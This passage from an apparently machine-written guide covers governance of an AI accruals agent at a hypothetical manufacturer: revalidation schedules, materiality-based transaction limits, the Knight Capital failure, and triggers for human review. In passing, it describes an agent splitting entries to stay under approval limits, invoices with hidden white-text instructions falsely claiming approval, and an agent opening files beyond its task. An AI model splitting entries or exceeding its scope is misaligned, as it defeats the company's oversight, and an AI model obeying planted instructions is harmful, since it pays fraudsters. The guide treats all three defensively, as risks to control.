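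- A 300-entry test takes 50 hours, as before. The two accountants can each spare five hours a day, so it lasts five working days.
- The agent posts 3,600 small entries a quarter without sign-off, or about 55 every working day. Signing off an entry takes two minutes.
- Every test comes back without an error, and the 180 days start when the test ends.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Staff hours | Permission ends |
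|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 January | First validation, on version 4.1 | 50 | 28 July |
| 1 March | The vendor gives notice that version 4.2 will replace 4.1 on 31 March | 0 | 28 July |
| 8–12 March | Northmere tests 4.2 in a copy of the ledger while 4.1 keeps working, and switches on 15 March | 50 | 8 September |
| 17 May | The vendor updates the model again, without notice | 0 | Lapsed |
| 18 May | The overnight regression tests show a change. Sign-off returns, and accountants check the 55 entries from 17 May | 5 | Lapsed |
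| 19–25 May | Retest, with sign-off from 18 to 25 May taking 11 hours | 61 | 21 November |
| 15–19 November | Retest before the 180 days run out | 50 | 17 May 2028 |

The total is 216 hours. Without the two updates, Northmere would have tested in January and July, for 100 hours.

The March update was much easier to handle than the one in May because Northmere had notice of it. Northmere handled it in a quiet week, and the agent never stopped working. If Northmere had done nothing until 31 March, the agent's permission would have lapsed on the last day of the quarter, when accruals peak. In May, the agent posted a day's entries, worth about $275,000, after its permission had ended. That was a breach, even though nobody at Northmere could have known at the time. If the regression tests had missed the change, the $400,000 cumulative limit would have stopped the agent during the following day.

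The November test could not have started later, because 15 to 19 November is the last full working week before the permission ends. If the test found too many errors, the agent would go back to needing sign-off, but Northmere would still have time to correct and retest it before the year-end close.

In practice, at least one test in a year would probably contain an error. An agent that gets 0.3 percent of its entries wrong would complete a 300-entry test without an error only about two times in five, so a board that insists on a perfect result will often suspend a good agent. If the board allows two errors, the same agent will pass about 94 percent of the time, but the board then has to accept an upper bound on the error rate of 2.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The board should decide how many errors to allow before the first test.

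The time needed for testing also limits how many model updates Northmere can accept before the arrangement stops saving time. Signing off all 14,400 small entries in a year would take 480 hours, so Northmere saves about 264 hours in this example, less the time spent on the checks that the cumulative limit requires. If the vendor changed its model every month, twelve tests would take 600 hours, more than having a person approve every entry. Northmere could then ask the vendor to pin a version for six months at a time. If the vendor refused, keeping human sign-off on the agent's entries would be the sensible choice. Cutting each test to 150 entries would halve the testing time, but even a test that found no errors would then leave an upper bound of about 2 percent on the error rate.

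## Setting the monetary thresholds

Northmere's specimen clause lets the agent post accruals of up to $20,000 each, and up to $400,000 in total before someone checks them. Those figures were placeholders. To replace them, the finance team has to decide how much error the accounts could contain without misleading an investor, then work back to the amounts the agent may handle alone. Auditors make the first decision in every audit, so their method is a good place to start, but their figure is far too high to use as a limit on a single entry.

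### How auditors set materiality

Auditors can't check every transaction, so they plan their work around the size of error that would matter to a reasonable investor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US listed companies, requires them to express that size as a specific amount. Its *AS 2105* (2010) requires auditors to consider the company's earnings and other relevant factors but doesn't prescribe a percentage.

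By convention, auditors set materiality for a profitable company at about 5 percent of a benchmark, usually pre-tax income. Northmere's pre-tax income is $60 million, so its materiality is $3.0 million. If a company barely broke even, 5 percent of its profit would be too small to be useful, so the auditor would probably use a smaller percentage of revenue or total assets instead.

The rule of thumb that errors of up to 5 percent are immaterial has no legal force. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), issued by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1999, describes a company whose errors overstated net income by 4 percent. Management and the auditor had decided that the errors were immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5 percent. The staff accepted the rule of thumb as a first step, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature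 or the law". A smaller error can still be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

SAB 99 sets out the SEC staff's views and is not a rule. It covers how to judge errors that have already been found, but not how an auditor should set materiality when planning an audit (Journal of Accountancy, 1999).

Companies don't always treat 5 percent of earnings as the ceiling for an immaterial error. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. The SEC had queried these companies, so they may not be typical. But the finding is a good reason for a board to set an AI agent's limits in advance, because the executives responsible for the agent will be tempted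 to choose a benchmark that makes its errors look small.

Auditors also set a second, lower figure, because several errors, each below $3.0 million, could add up to more than that without being found. The PCAOB calls this figure tolerable misstatement. The US standards for other audits call it performance materiality, according to INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, a summary from Colombia's institute of public accountants. Auditors commonly set it at 50 to 75 percent of materiality. Northmere uses 75 percent, or $2.25 million. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the errors they found in earlier years, so a company with a poor record can expect a lower figure.

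The smallest figure is the amount below which an auditor treats an error as clearly trivial and leaves it off the list of errors to evaluate. It is often about 5 percent of materiality, which would be $150,000 at Northmere.

A company can't ignore an error just because its auditor would call it trivial. The SEC staff's SAB 99 says the legal duty to keep accurate books covers immaterial errors too. Under this guidance, insignificant errors from routine processes generally do not breach the duty, but leaving a known error in the books is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it would cost little. Reversing a journal entry takes a few minutes, so Northmere should correct every wrong entry it finds.

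US auditors do not normally publish their materiality figures, so *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the amounts auditors used, had to rely on documents that the eight largest accounting firms had given the PCAOB for inspections. Northmere's audit committee can ask its auditor for the figure. The auditor may not want the finance staff to know it exactly, since someone could then keep a deliberate misstatement just small enough to escape attention. The finance team can instead base the agent's limits on its own estimate of materiality, as Northmere has done here.

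### Why one entry needs a much lower limit

Northmere's materiality of $3.0 million would be unsuitable as a per-item limit because it applies to the total error in the accounts from every source, including the staff's own mistakes. A single wrong entry of $2.9 million would use up nearly all of it, and a second of that size would exceed it. Performance materiality is also a total, so it would be just as unsuitable. With a per-item limit of $3.0 million, none of Northmere's 4,000 quarterly entries would need a person's approval.

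Northmere can't count on errors in opposite directions cancelling out, either. SEC staff expect companies to consider each error separately and then all of them together. In their example, a company that materially overstates its revenue has misleading accounts even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and so reports the right profit.

Another approach is to give the agent the same limit as an accountant doing the same job. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea from its final guidance in October, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

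A company has to limit the total value of an agent's entries as well as the value of each one, because an agent can repeat one mistake far more often than an accountant would.

### Four limits and the failures they stop

A company can limit an agent's transactions in four ways.

| Limit | What it covers | Failure it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item | One entry or payment | One large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns $9,000 into $90,000 |
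| Cumulative | Everything the agent has handled since the last independent check | A small mistake that the agent repeats for weeks |
| Daily | Everything the agent handles in one day | A software loop that posts a month's entries in an hour |
| Per-counterparty | Everything for one supplier or customer over a set period, such as a month | A fraud or misunderstanding that involves one supplier |

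A daily limit should cover the number of entries as well as their value. An agent stuck in a loop could post thousands of $40 entries long before it reached a dollar limit.

An agent that passes accuracy tests still needs these limits, because it could read an invoice correctly and pay it twice. In *Response to Consultation*, Naresh R, an individual commenting on the FSB's June draft, distinguishes inaccurate outputs from actions that are excessive, in the wrong order or hard to reverse, and suggests that the two need different controls.

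The simplest way around a per-item limit is to split the amount. With a limit of $25,000, an agent could record a $60,000 accrual as three entries of $20,000, and none would go to a person for approval. Employees sometimes do this to avoid asking for approval. An agent might do it without intending to deceive, because its goal is to finish the close and smaller entries go through. If other agents can read its work, they may copy the method.

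To prevent entries from being split to stay under the limit, the ledger software should add related entries together before checking the total. It's better to group entries that share a purchase order or contract and cover the same period than to group by supplier alone, which would flag too many legitimate payments. For example, a foundry that sends four genuine bills of $9,000 a month would exceed a $25,000 limit every month. The controller can also count the entries just below the limit. If 90 entries fall between $22,500 and $25,000 and only 30 fall between $20,000 and $22,500, somebody should find out why.

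### What one faulty rule could do at Northmere

The finance team proposes raising the per-item limit from $20,000 to $25,000. January's validation covered entries only up to $20,000, so the higher limit can't take effect until a test has covered entries between $20,000 and $25,000.

The limit's effect depends on the mix of entries. Northmere's accountants planned their tests around a quarter with $30 million of medium and large entries. In a quarter with fewer of these entries, the 4,000 entries might divide like this.

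| Size of entry | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $25,000 (needs sign-off) | 320 | $11.2 million | $35,000 |
| $25,000 or less (agent posts alone) | 3,680 | $36.8 million | $10,000 |
| All entries | 4,000 | $48.0 million | $12,000 |

People would approve only 8 percent of the entries, but those contain 23 percent of the money. A single wrong entry could put at most $25,000 in the wrong place, and it would take 90 wrong entries of that size to reach performance materiality.

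Suppose the agent gets 1 percent of entries wrong and the errors are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely. About 37 of the 3,680 entries will be wrong, worth a total of about $368,000. The number would seldom exceed 50, or about $500,000. If nobody corrected the errors for a year, they would total about $1.5 million, which is still less than performance materiality.

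A faulty posting rule is much worse. The entries are spread evenly over ten rules, so a rule that is wrong all quarter misposts 368 entries worth $3.68 million. That is more than Northmere's materiality, even though no entry exceeds the per-item limit, and about a quarter of the $15 million Northmere earns before tax in an average quarter. Without any sign-off, the same fault would have affected $4.8 million, so the limit prevents less than a quarter of the damage.

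These figures assume that a wrong entry is wrong by its full amount, which often won't be the case. A rule that estimates every freight bill 10 percent too high would overstate costs by $368,000, while one that charges freight to the wrong expense account might leave profit unchanged. But the board can't know in advance which kind of fault will occur, so it should plan for the worst one.

### How often somebody has to check

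The cumulative limit determines how long a faulty rule can run. Northmere divides its performance materiality of $2.25 million by three, which gives $750,000 per rule. The divisor is a judgement that allows for three rules failing at the same time, which could happen if freight, customs and warehousing costs all came from one carrier's data. As a cross-check, $750,000 is also 5 percent of an average quarter's pre-tax income.

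A quarter has 13 weeks, so the interval between checks follows from the amount each rule posts in a week:

$3.68 million ÷ 13 ≈ $283,000 a week

$750,000 ÷ $283,000 ≈ 2.65 weeks

A rule posts about $566,000 in the two weeks after a check. In three weeks it would post $849,000, which is over the limit, so each rule needs an independent check every two weeks.

A person, or software that doesn't depend on the agent, does the check by comparing entries with their supporting documents. If a fault affects every entry under a rule, checking one entry is enough to find it. If it affects one in five, a random sample of 14 will include at least one wrong entry about 95 percent of the time. The count returns to zero only after the check finds no errors or the accountants have corrected the ones it found.

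In a worse case, a bad model update could affect all ten rules instead of three. If the accountants checked every rule on the same day every two weeks, the agent could post $5.66 million between checks. Checking one rule each working day would reduce the largest unchecked total to about $3.1 million, which still exceeds materiality.

Northmere's board therefore also sets a limit of $2.25 million for the agent as a whole. To stay within it, the accountants check two rules each working day, so that they check every rule each week. This keeps the unchecked total to about $1.7 million at most. The $750,000 limit is still useful because it stops a rule if its volume suddenly rises or somebody misses its checks. The $400,000 placeholder for the whole agent would have been too low, since the agent now posts about $566,000 on an average day and would have had to stop before the end of its first day.

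The overnight regression tests should catch most faults that affect every rule, usually after a single day's entries. The limit for the whole agent is a backstop in case they don't. Faults can also come from outside the accruals agent. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Uniqus Consultech, gives the example of an accounts payable agent that gets the timing of a delivery wrong. The accrual for goods received but not yet billed can then end up in the wrong period, even though the accruals agent followed its rule.

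Uniqus Consultech also recommends independently validating an agent's figure before it affects a financial record. Northmere's software could hold any accrual that differs by more than 30 percent from the average of the last three bills. This would stop some bad entries immediately, but it can't replace the weekly check because it would miss an entry for the right amount in the wrong account.

The weekly schedule is only a planning aid, because accruals cluster at the end of the month. A freight rule that posts 70 percent of its monthly total in the last three days would post about $859,000 in that time and exceed its limit before finishing. The software should enforce the dollar limit regardless of the date, and the accountants should plan an extra check midway through the close.

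They also need to check every rule after the quarter's last entry and before the company publishes its results. Otherwise, up to $2.25 million of unchecked entries could go into the published accounts, where mistakes are much harder to correct.

### Other error rates and entry sizes

The table below keeps the 3,680 entries and ten rules but changes the average entry size. The last row uses the $750,000 limit for one rule and rounds down to whole weeks.

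| | Average of $5,000 | Average of $10,000 | Average of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misposted in a quarter at a 0.1% error rate | $18,400 | $36,800 | $73,600 |
| Misposted in a quarter at a 1% error rate | $184,000 | $368,000 | $736,000 |
| Misposted in a quarter at a 3% error rate | $552,000 | $1.10 million | $2.21 million |
| Misposted if one rule is wrong all quarter | $1.84 million | $3.68 million | $7.36 million |
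| Longest time between checks of a rule | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Northmere's accountants planned their tests using a quarter close to the first column, with small entries averaging $5,000. In such a quarter, the errors from one faulty rule would not exceed materiality by themselves. The finance team should therefore repeat the calculation when the mix of entries changes, and certainly when anyone proposes a higher per-item limit.

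A more accurate agent makes fewer scattered errors, but when a rule fails, every entry under that rule is wrong, however low the agent's usual error rate. An agent with a 0.1 percent error rate therefore needs a cumulative limit almost as much as one with a 1 percent rate.

A higher error rate leaves less room for a faulty rule. At 1 percent, scattered errors use up $368,000 of the $2.25 million performance materiality. Dividing the rest by three leaves about $627,000 per rule, which still allows a check every two weeks. At 3 percent, scattered errors use up $1.10 million, leaving about $382,000 per rule, and that limit alone would require a weekly check. At about 6 percent, scattered errors alone would reach performance materiality, and the agent should not post anything without sign-off.

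The limits also depend on the company's profit. If Northmere's pre-tax income fell to $40 million, its materiality would fall to $2.0 million and performance materiality to $1.5 million. The limit per rule would fall to $500,000, and each rule would need a weekly check. The limit for the whole agent would be $1.5 million, less than the $1.7 million that builds up under the present schedule, so Northmere would have to check more than two rules a day. The PCAOB requires auditors to reconsider materiality when actual results differ substantially from the estimates used to set it, and Northmere should reconsider its limits at the same time.

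### Payments

Northmere can reverse a wrong accrual but may not be able to recover a wrong payment. Payment limits should therefore start from the annual loss the board will tolerate, which is $500,000 at Northmere, rather than from accounting materiality, which is six times as high.

If the limits for accruals were applied to payments, losses would quickly exceed the $500,000 tolerance. If a fault sent $283,000 a week to the wrong account, the loss would pass that amount before a check held every two weeks, and the money would already be gone. The main control on payments therefore has to operate before release.

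In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) gave examples of controls on agents that execute financial transactions, particularly with customers' funds. One is to require approval by one person, or by two (dual authorisation), for transactions above a certain value. Another is to block agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person must carry out the transaction. The FSB suggested no amount, which is reasonable because a figure that suited a large bank would be useless at Northmere.

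Northmere requires a person to approve every payment run. It now also requires a second approver for any payment above $50,000, so that one approver's mistake on one payment can't use more than a tenth of the year's tolerance. The same threshold applies to each supplier's monthly total, because otherwise a fraudster could avoid the second approval by splitting $120,000 into three invoices of $40,000.

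A per-counterparty limit could also handle the script that pays the rent. If the rent is $30,000 a month, the board could let the script pay the landlord exactly that amount once a month. A different amount or a second payment would need sign-off.

The board may later consider letting the agent release small invoices by itself. It can estimate the annual loss by multiplying the total value of those payments by the error rate and by the share of the money that Northmere would not recover. With 6,000 payments a year averaging $2,000, an error rate of 0.5 percent and 40 percent of the money unrecovered, the loss would be $24,000. That loss looks acceptable, but the estimate assumes that errors are scattered, as the 1 percent calculation for accruals did. A fraudster who discovered that nobody reviewed invoices below $5,000 would send many of them, so it would be essential to set monthly limits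 for each supplier and for the agent in total.

### Automated trading and Knight Capital

Stockbrokers have had to put limits like these on automated trading since 2011. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and similar trading systems. The rule's text, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total. The controls must also reject orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

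The rule therefore combines per-item and cumulative limits with something close to a daily limit, and its threshold for each customer works like a per-counterparty limit. It also requires the broker to stop an order that exceeds a limit before it reaches the market, so a warning to staff is not enough.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen without such a stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. This code split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the system and did not retest the old code.

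In July 2012, Knight was installing new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the signal for the new software activated old code on the eighth server. That code kept sending orders because it no longer counted the ones already filled.

Knight was processing only 212 small customer orders with that code. In about 45 minutes, the code sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

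Knight had a limit on the price of each order, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's main monitoring screen didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it was coming from.

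Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no written procedures for responding to an incident like this.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings about its conduct.

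Knight's failure is very close to the one Northmere has to guard against. Each order was small, the fault repeated, and the function that should have counted the total was no longer working. The cases differ in that Knight's software followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, and journal entries are far easier to reverse than trades. Northmere should test its cumulative limit whenever the ledger software changes, by having the agent post entries in a copy of the ledger until the limit stops it.

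The SEC has not told brokers what thresholds to set. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, SEC staff said in 2014 only that choosing an amount requires "reasonable business judgment". But brokers must be able to defend their choice. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or did not record why their thresholds were reasonable. Others relied on several systems without considering their combined effect.

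One good practice in FINRA's *Market Access Controls* is to set detailed limits that add up to a reasonable total. Northmere has ten limits of $750,000, which add up to far too much, so it relies on the limit for the whole agent to keep the total reasonable.

FINRA also criticises firms that lacked adequate procedures for changing thresholds during the day and for returning temporary thresholds to their old values. If Northmere's board approves a higher limit for the year-end close, it should record the reason and an end date, and the ledger software should restore the old limit automatically on that date.

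## Listing the events that require a human whatever the amount

Northmere's dollar limits would let its agent post a $4,000 entry without human approval. That is usually fine, since $4,000 is about 0.1 percent of the company's accounting materiality, but an occasional entry of that size could mislead investors, break a law or hide a theft. A dollar limit low enough to catch such an entry would send nearly everything to a person, so the board also needs a list of events that require human approval whatever the amount.

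### Why a small error can matter

In SAB 99, SEC staff list nine considerations that can make a small misstatement material. Five of them involve a threshold that even a tiny error can move a company across if it is close enough. Such an error can turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or keep a company within the terms of a loan. It can also affect whether the company complies with a regulation or whether its executives earn a bonus.

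The other considerations depend more on context. A small error may hide a change in a trend, affect a part of the business that management has called important, or conceal an unlawful transaction. An error in a bank balance is also harder to excuse than one of the same size in an estimate, such as a forecast of returns.

If Northmere's finance department enters its loan terms, bonus targets and analysts' forecasts into the ledger, the software can compare the latest results with each. Software is much worse at recognising an unlawful transaction. A $4,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee looks the same in the ledger as a genuine fee, although the software could at least hold the first payment to any new consultant for human review.

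SEC staff also warn companies not to assume that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial. A manager could prompt one by telling an agent to find $50,000 of savings before the quarter ends. Northmere should therefore treat any instruction that gives an agent a profit target as a trigger for review by someone other than the manager who wrote it.

### Four groups of triggers

| Group | Examples | Why a person has to look |
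|---|---|---|
| Legal | Refusing credit to an individual in the EU | The applicant may have a right to a human decision |
| Accounting | Estimates that need judgement, deals with related parties, unusual or late manual entries | The documents may not settle the right answer, or somebody may want a particular one |
| Fraud | A new payee, changed bank details, an urgent request | Thieves use all three to get money out before anyone checks |
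| System | Low confidence, conflicting data, an instruction inside a document | The agent may be facing something its tests did not cover |

A related party is a person or business with close ties to the company. Suppose Northmere rents a warehouse from a director's brother for $4,000 a month. The amount is trivial, but shareholders would want to know whether the rent is fair. The agent can't identify the family connection from an invoice, so somebody has to keep a list of related parties for the ledger to check against.

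Northmere can identify unusual and late entries using the warning signs in the PCAOB's auditing standard on fraud. These include entries in seldom-used accounts, entries by people who rarely make them, and entries made after the end of a period with little explanation.

Every payment run at Northmere already needs approval, so a fraud trigger takes the suspicious payment out of the run and shows it to the approver separately, with the reason, instead of as one line among 200. This applies to the first payment after a change of bank details, even though an employee made the change by hand, because the fraudster may have fooled the employee too. The software can also detect urgency by comparing dates, whatever the email's tone, such as when a supplier's contract allows 60 days and an email asks for payment in two.

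Apart from a low confidence score, the simplest system trigger is conflicting data, such as a purchase order that lists 40 castings and a delivery record that lists 60.

Northmere also requires a person to handle any document that contains instructions for the agent, since a legitimate invoice would have none. A fraudulent one might include, in white text on a white background, a claim that the controller has already approved payment. Detection software will miss some of these instructions, so restricting what the agent can reach matters more than detection.

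In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board suggests another system trigger, which is to require human approval when an agent takes a step outside its original scope. It also suggests watching for agents that query more databases than their task needs. If Northmere's accruals agent opened the payroll file, someone should find out why, even if the agent posted nothing.

### What the law requires of people

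Some laws require a human decision in certain cases, but others require only an explanation or a person who answers for the result, even though directors may hear that the law requires "a human in the loop". A company that confuses these duties could add approvals that no law requires and still omit a mandatory notice.

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR) gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

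Suppose Northmere opens a sales office in Dublin and uses an AI agent there to decide which shops may buy on credit. Article 22 protects individuals, so it could cover a shop owned by a sole trader but not one owned by a company. If no exception applies, a person has to make any significant decision about the sole trader. If Northmere relies on the contract or consent exception, a person has to intervene when the sole trader asks for one.

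Adding a clerk at the end of an automated process may not be enough to comply with the GDPR. In a ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if lenders give it a determining role in granting credit (summarised in the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the prohibition applies even if the individual never invokes it.

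Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own. The 2016 text therefore still applies.

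Britain has already replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the new test, which is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A process in which a clerk approves every score without reading the file would probably fail this test.

The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting fraud. The maker will have to design it so that people can oversee it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a lender that uses it will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to override an output or stop the system, but the Act does not require them to approve each loan. Article 14, as published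 on Mishcon de Reya's website, requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Delays in writing technical standards contributed to the decision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A private lender's system that is already in service on the new date will come under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious which of a vendor's frequent model updates would count as significant, so a lender would be wise to agree on that with the vendor beforehand.

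In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B allow a machine to refuse credit but require the lender to give reasons. A consumer lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that states the specific main reasons or explains the right to ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures when the refusal relies on a credit report.

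Regulation B also covers businesses. If Northmere refuses to let an American shop buy on credit, it must tell the shop within a reasonable time and give written reasons if the shop asks in writing within 60 days. Northmere should hold any refusal for human review if the agent's records don't show a specific reason. The law doesn't require this, but without it Northmere could be unable to give the shop its reasons.

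Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify in each annual or quarterly report that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an officer who wilfully certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Neither section requires the officers to approve individual entries, but they can't pass their responsibility to an AI agent, so they have a strong personal interest in a good list of events that require a human.

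| Law | What it requires | Must a person make each decision? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision, or a human on request under some exceptions | Yes, for significant decisions about individuals, unless an exception applies | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people who can override or stop a credit-scoring system | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
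| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Notice of a refusal, with reasons or a right to ask for them | No | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sections 302 and 906 | Certification of the accounts by named officers | No | In force |

None of these laws requires a person to approve a routine accrual. Northmere itself will have chosen nearly all the triggers for the work its agent does now.

### Writing a trigger that software can test

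"Unusual transactions need approval" sounds sensible, but the ledger can't apply it. Northmere replaces it with three conditions.

1. The entry uses a pair of accounts that appeared together fewer than three times in the previous 12 months.
2. The amount differs by more than 30 percent from the average of the supplier's last three bills.
3. The entry changes an accounting period that has already closed.

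Each condition has a yes-or-no answer that comes from records the agent can't edit. The full trigger must also specify who approves the entry and what happens if data is missing.

> *This example is invented.* The ledger holds any entry that meets one of the three conditions until the financial controller approves it, and shows the controller which condition the entry met. If the ledger lacks the data to test a condition, it treats the condition as met.

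A new supplier does not yet have three past bills, so without the rule on missing data, the second condition would let through the supplier that deserves the most attention.

Before turning the trigger on, the finance team runs it on a past quarter's 3,680 entries of $25,000 or less. Suppose the first condition stops 37 entries, the second 110 and the third 18. Fifteen entries meet two conditions, so the trigger stops 150 different entries, or about 4 percent. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the work takes 25 hours a quarter.

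The trial may also show that a condition needs adjusting. For example, heating bills rise every November, so the second condition would stop the same harmless entries each year. Comparing each bill with the previous November's would work better.

Someone who knows which events trigger human review can avoid them. For example, a dishonest employee could submit false invoices for the usual amount, and the agent would post them to the usual accounts. Northmere therefore also needs to check a random sample of entries that did not trigger a review.

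### A $4,000 entry and a $20,000 entry

By 13 January 2028, Northmere has closed its December books and drafted its annual results, which show pre-tax income of $59,998,000. Executives share a $900,000 bonus if pre-tax income, before deducting the bonus, reaches $60 million.

A freight carrier sends a data file that corrects a December bill. The agent prepares an entry reducing December's freight costs by $4,000, which would raise pre-tax income to $60,002,000. The entry is well below every dollar limit and may be correct, but it would earn the executives $900,000.

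The closed-period condition stops the entry, and so does a second trigger. This trigger holds any profit-raising entry made after the first draft of the results if that draft is within $150,000 of a bonus target, a loan term or another threshold on Northmere's list. It holds every such entry because several small ones could together take the company past a threshold. If ten corrections of $300 each did so, a trigger that stopped only the entry that crossed the threshold would send the approver a single $300 correction, and the approver would see nothing wrong with it.

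The controller confirms the correction, then asks whether other carriers have sent any. Two have, by email, and nobody has recorded them. They add $7,000 to December's costs, so the correct pre-tax income is $59,995,000, and there is no bonus. The agent's own entry was correct, but it processed the favorable correction first because that one came in a data file.

The controller shares in the bonus, so Northmere also sends the entry to the chair of the audit committee before it publishes the results. SEC accounting staff discuss a related conflict in conference material from PLI (2022), which trains lawyers. They write that a company's judgement of an error is not objective if it is influenced by worries about consequences, such as having to take back executives' pay.

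The $20,000 accrual is for November's gas, which heats the furnaces at Northmere's main plant. The supplier's last three bills were $19,400, $20,300 and $20,600, an average of $20,100, so the accrual is about 0.5 percent below that average. The agent posts it on 30 November, while the month is still open.

| Test | $4,000 freight correction | $20,000 gas accrual |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pair of accounts rare? | No | No |
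| Does the amount differ by more than 30 percent from recent bills? | No | No |
| Has the period closed? | Yes | No |
| Does it raise profit after the first draft, near a line? | Yes, $2,000 below the bonus target | No |
| Do the documents conflict or contain instructions? | No | No |
| Result | A person decides | The agent posts it |

The gas accrual still counts towards the cumulative limits, and the accountants may include it in their weekly check. Any error in the estimate will show when the bill arrives in December.

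### When there are too many triggers

Triggers that each seem to add little work when proposed can together add a lot. Suppose Northmere has a dozen triggers, each independently stopping 3 percent of entries. Together they would stop about 31 percent, or roughly 1,130 entries a quarter. At ten minutes each, these would take the controller's team 188 hours, compared with 123 hours to approve all 3,680 entries at two minutes each.

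In practice, nobody would spend the 188 hours needed to review all 1,130 held entries for ten minutes each. The team would start to glance at them, including the few that needed the full ten minutes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of people's tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A long queue of mostly harmless entries is an example of a context that encourages over-reliance.

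Northmere can judge a trigger by comparing the error rate among the entries it stops with the rate among all entries. Suppose the agent gets 1 percent of all entries wrong. If 11 of the 110 entries stopped by the 30 percent condition are wrong, that condition is ten times better than random selection and worth keeping. Another trigger might stop round amounts, which auditors also treat as a warning sign. If two of the 200 entries it stops are wrong, it does no better than random selection, probably because accruals are estimates and accountants often round them.

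The round-number trigger may be worth dropping, but a low error count could also mean that the approvers have stopped checking. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Someone who did not approve the entries should recheck a random sample. A sample of sixty would be too small to rule out an error rate of 5 percent.

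If the recheck confirms the low count, Northmere can run the trigger silently for two quarters. The ledger marks the entries it would have held but lets the agent post them, and reviewers check a sample afterwards. If the marked entries are no worse than the rest, the company removes the trigger and records why. The chief financial officer can remove a trigger she added, after consulting the validator, but only the board can remove one it wrote into the clause.

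As with the accuracy tests, Northmere should decide in advance what result would justify retiring a trigger, because an approver who has grown tired of a trigger will easily believe that it never catches anything.

Error counts are a poor guide to whether a trigger for rare events is worth keeping. The trigger for instructions hidden in documents might stop three invoices a year, all harmless, and take up half an hour of staff time. Northmere should still keep it, because a single real attack could cost far more than all the checking. A legal trigger should stay until the law changes or the company gives up the activity. If Northmere closed its Dublin office and stopped selling on credit to individuals in the EU, it could retire the Article 22 trigger the same day.

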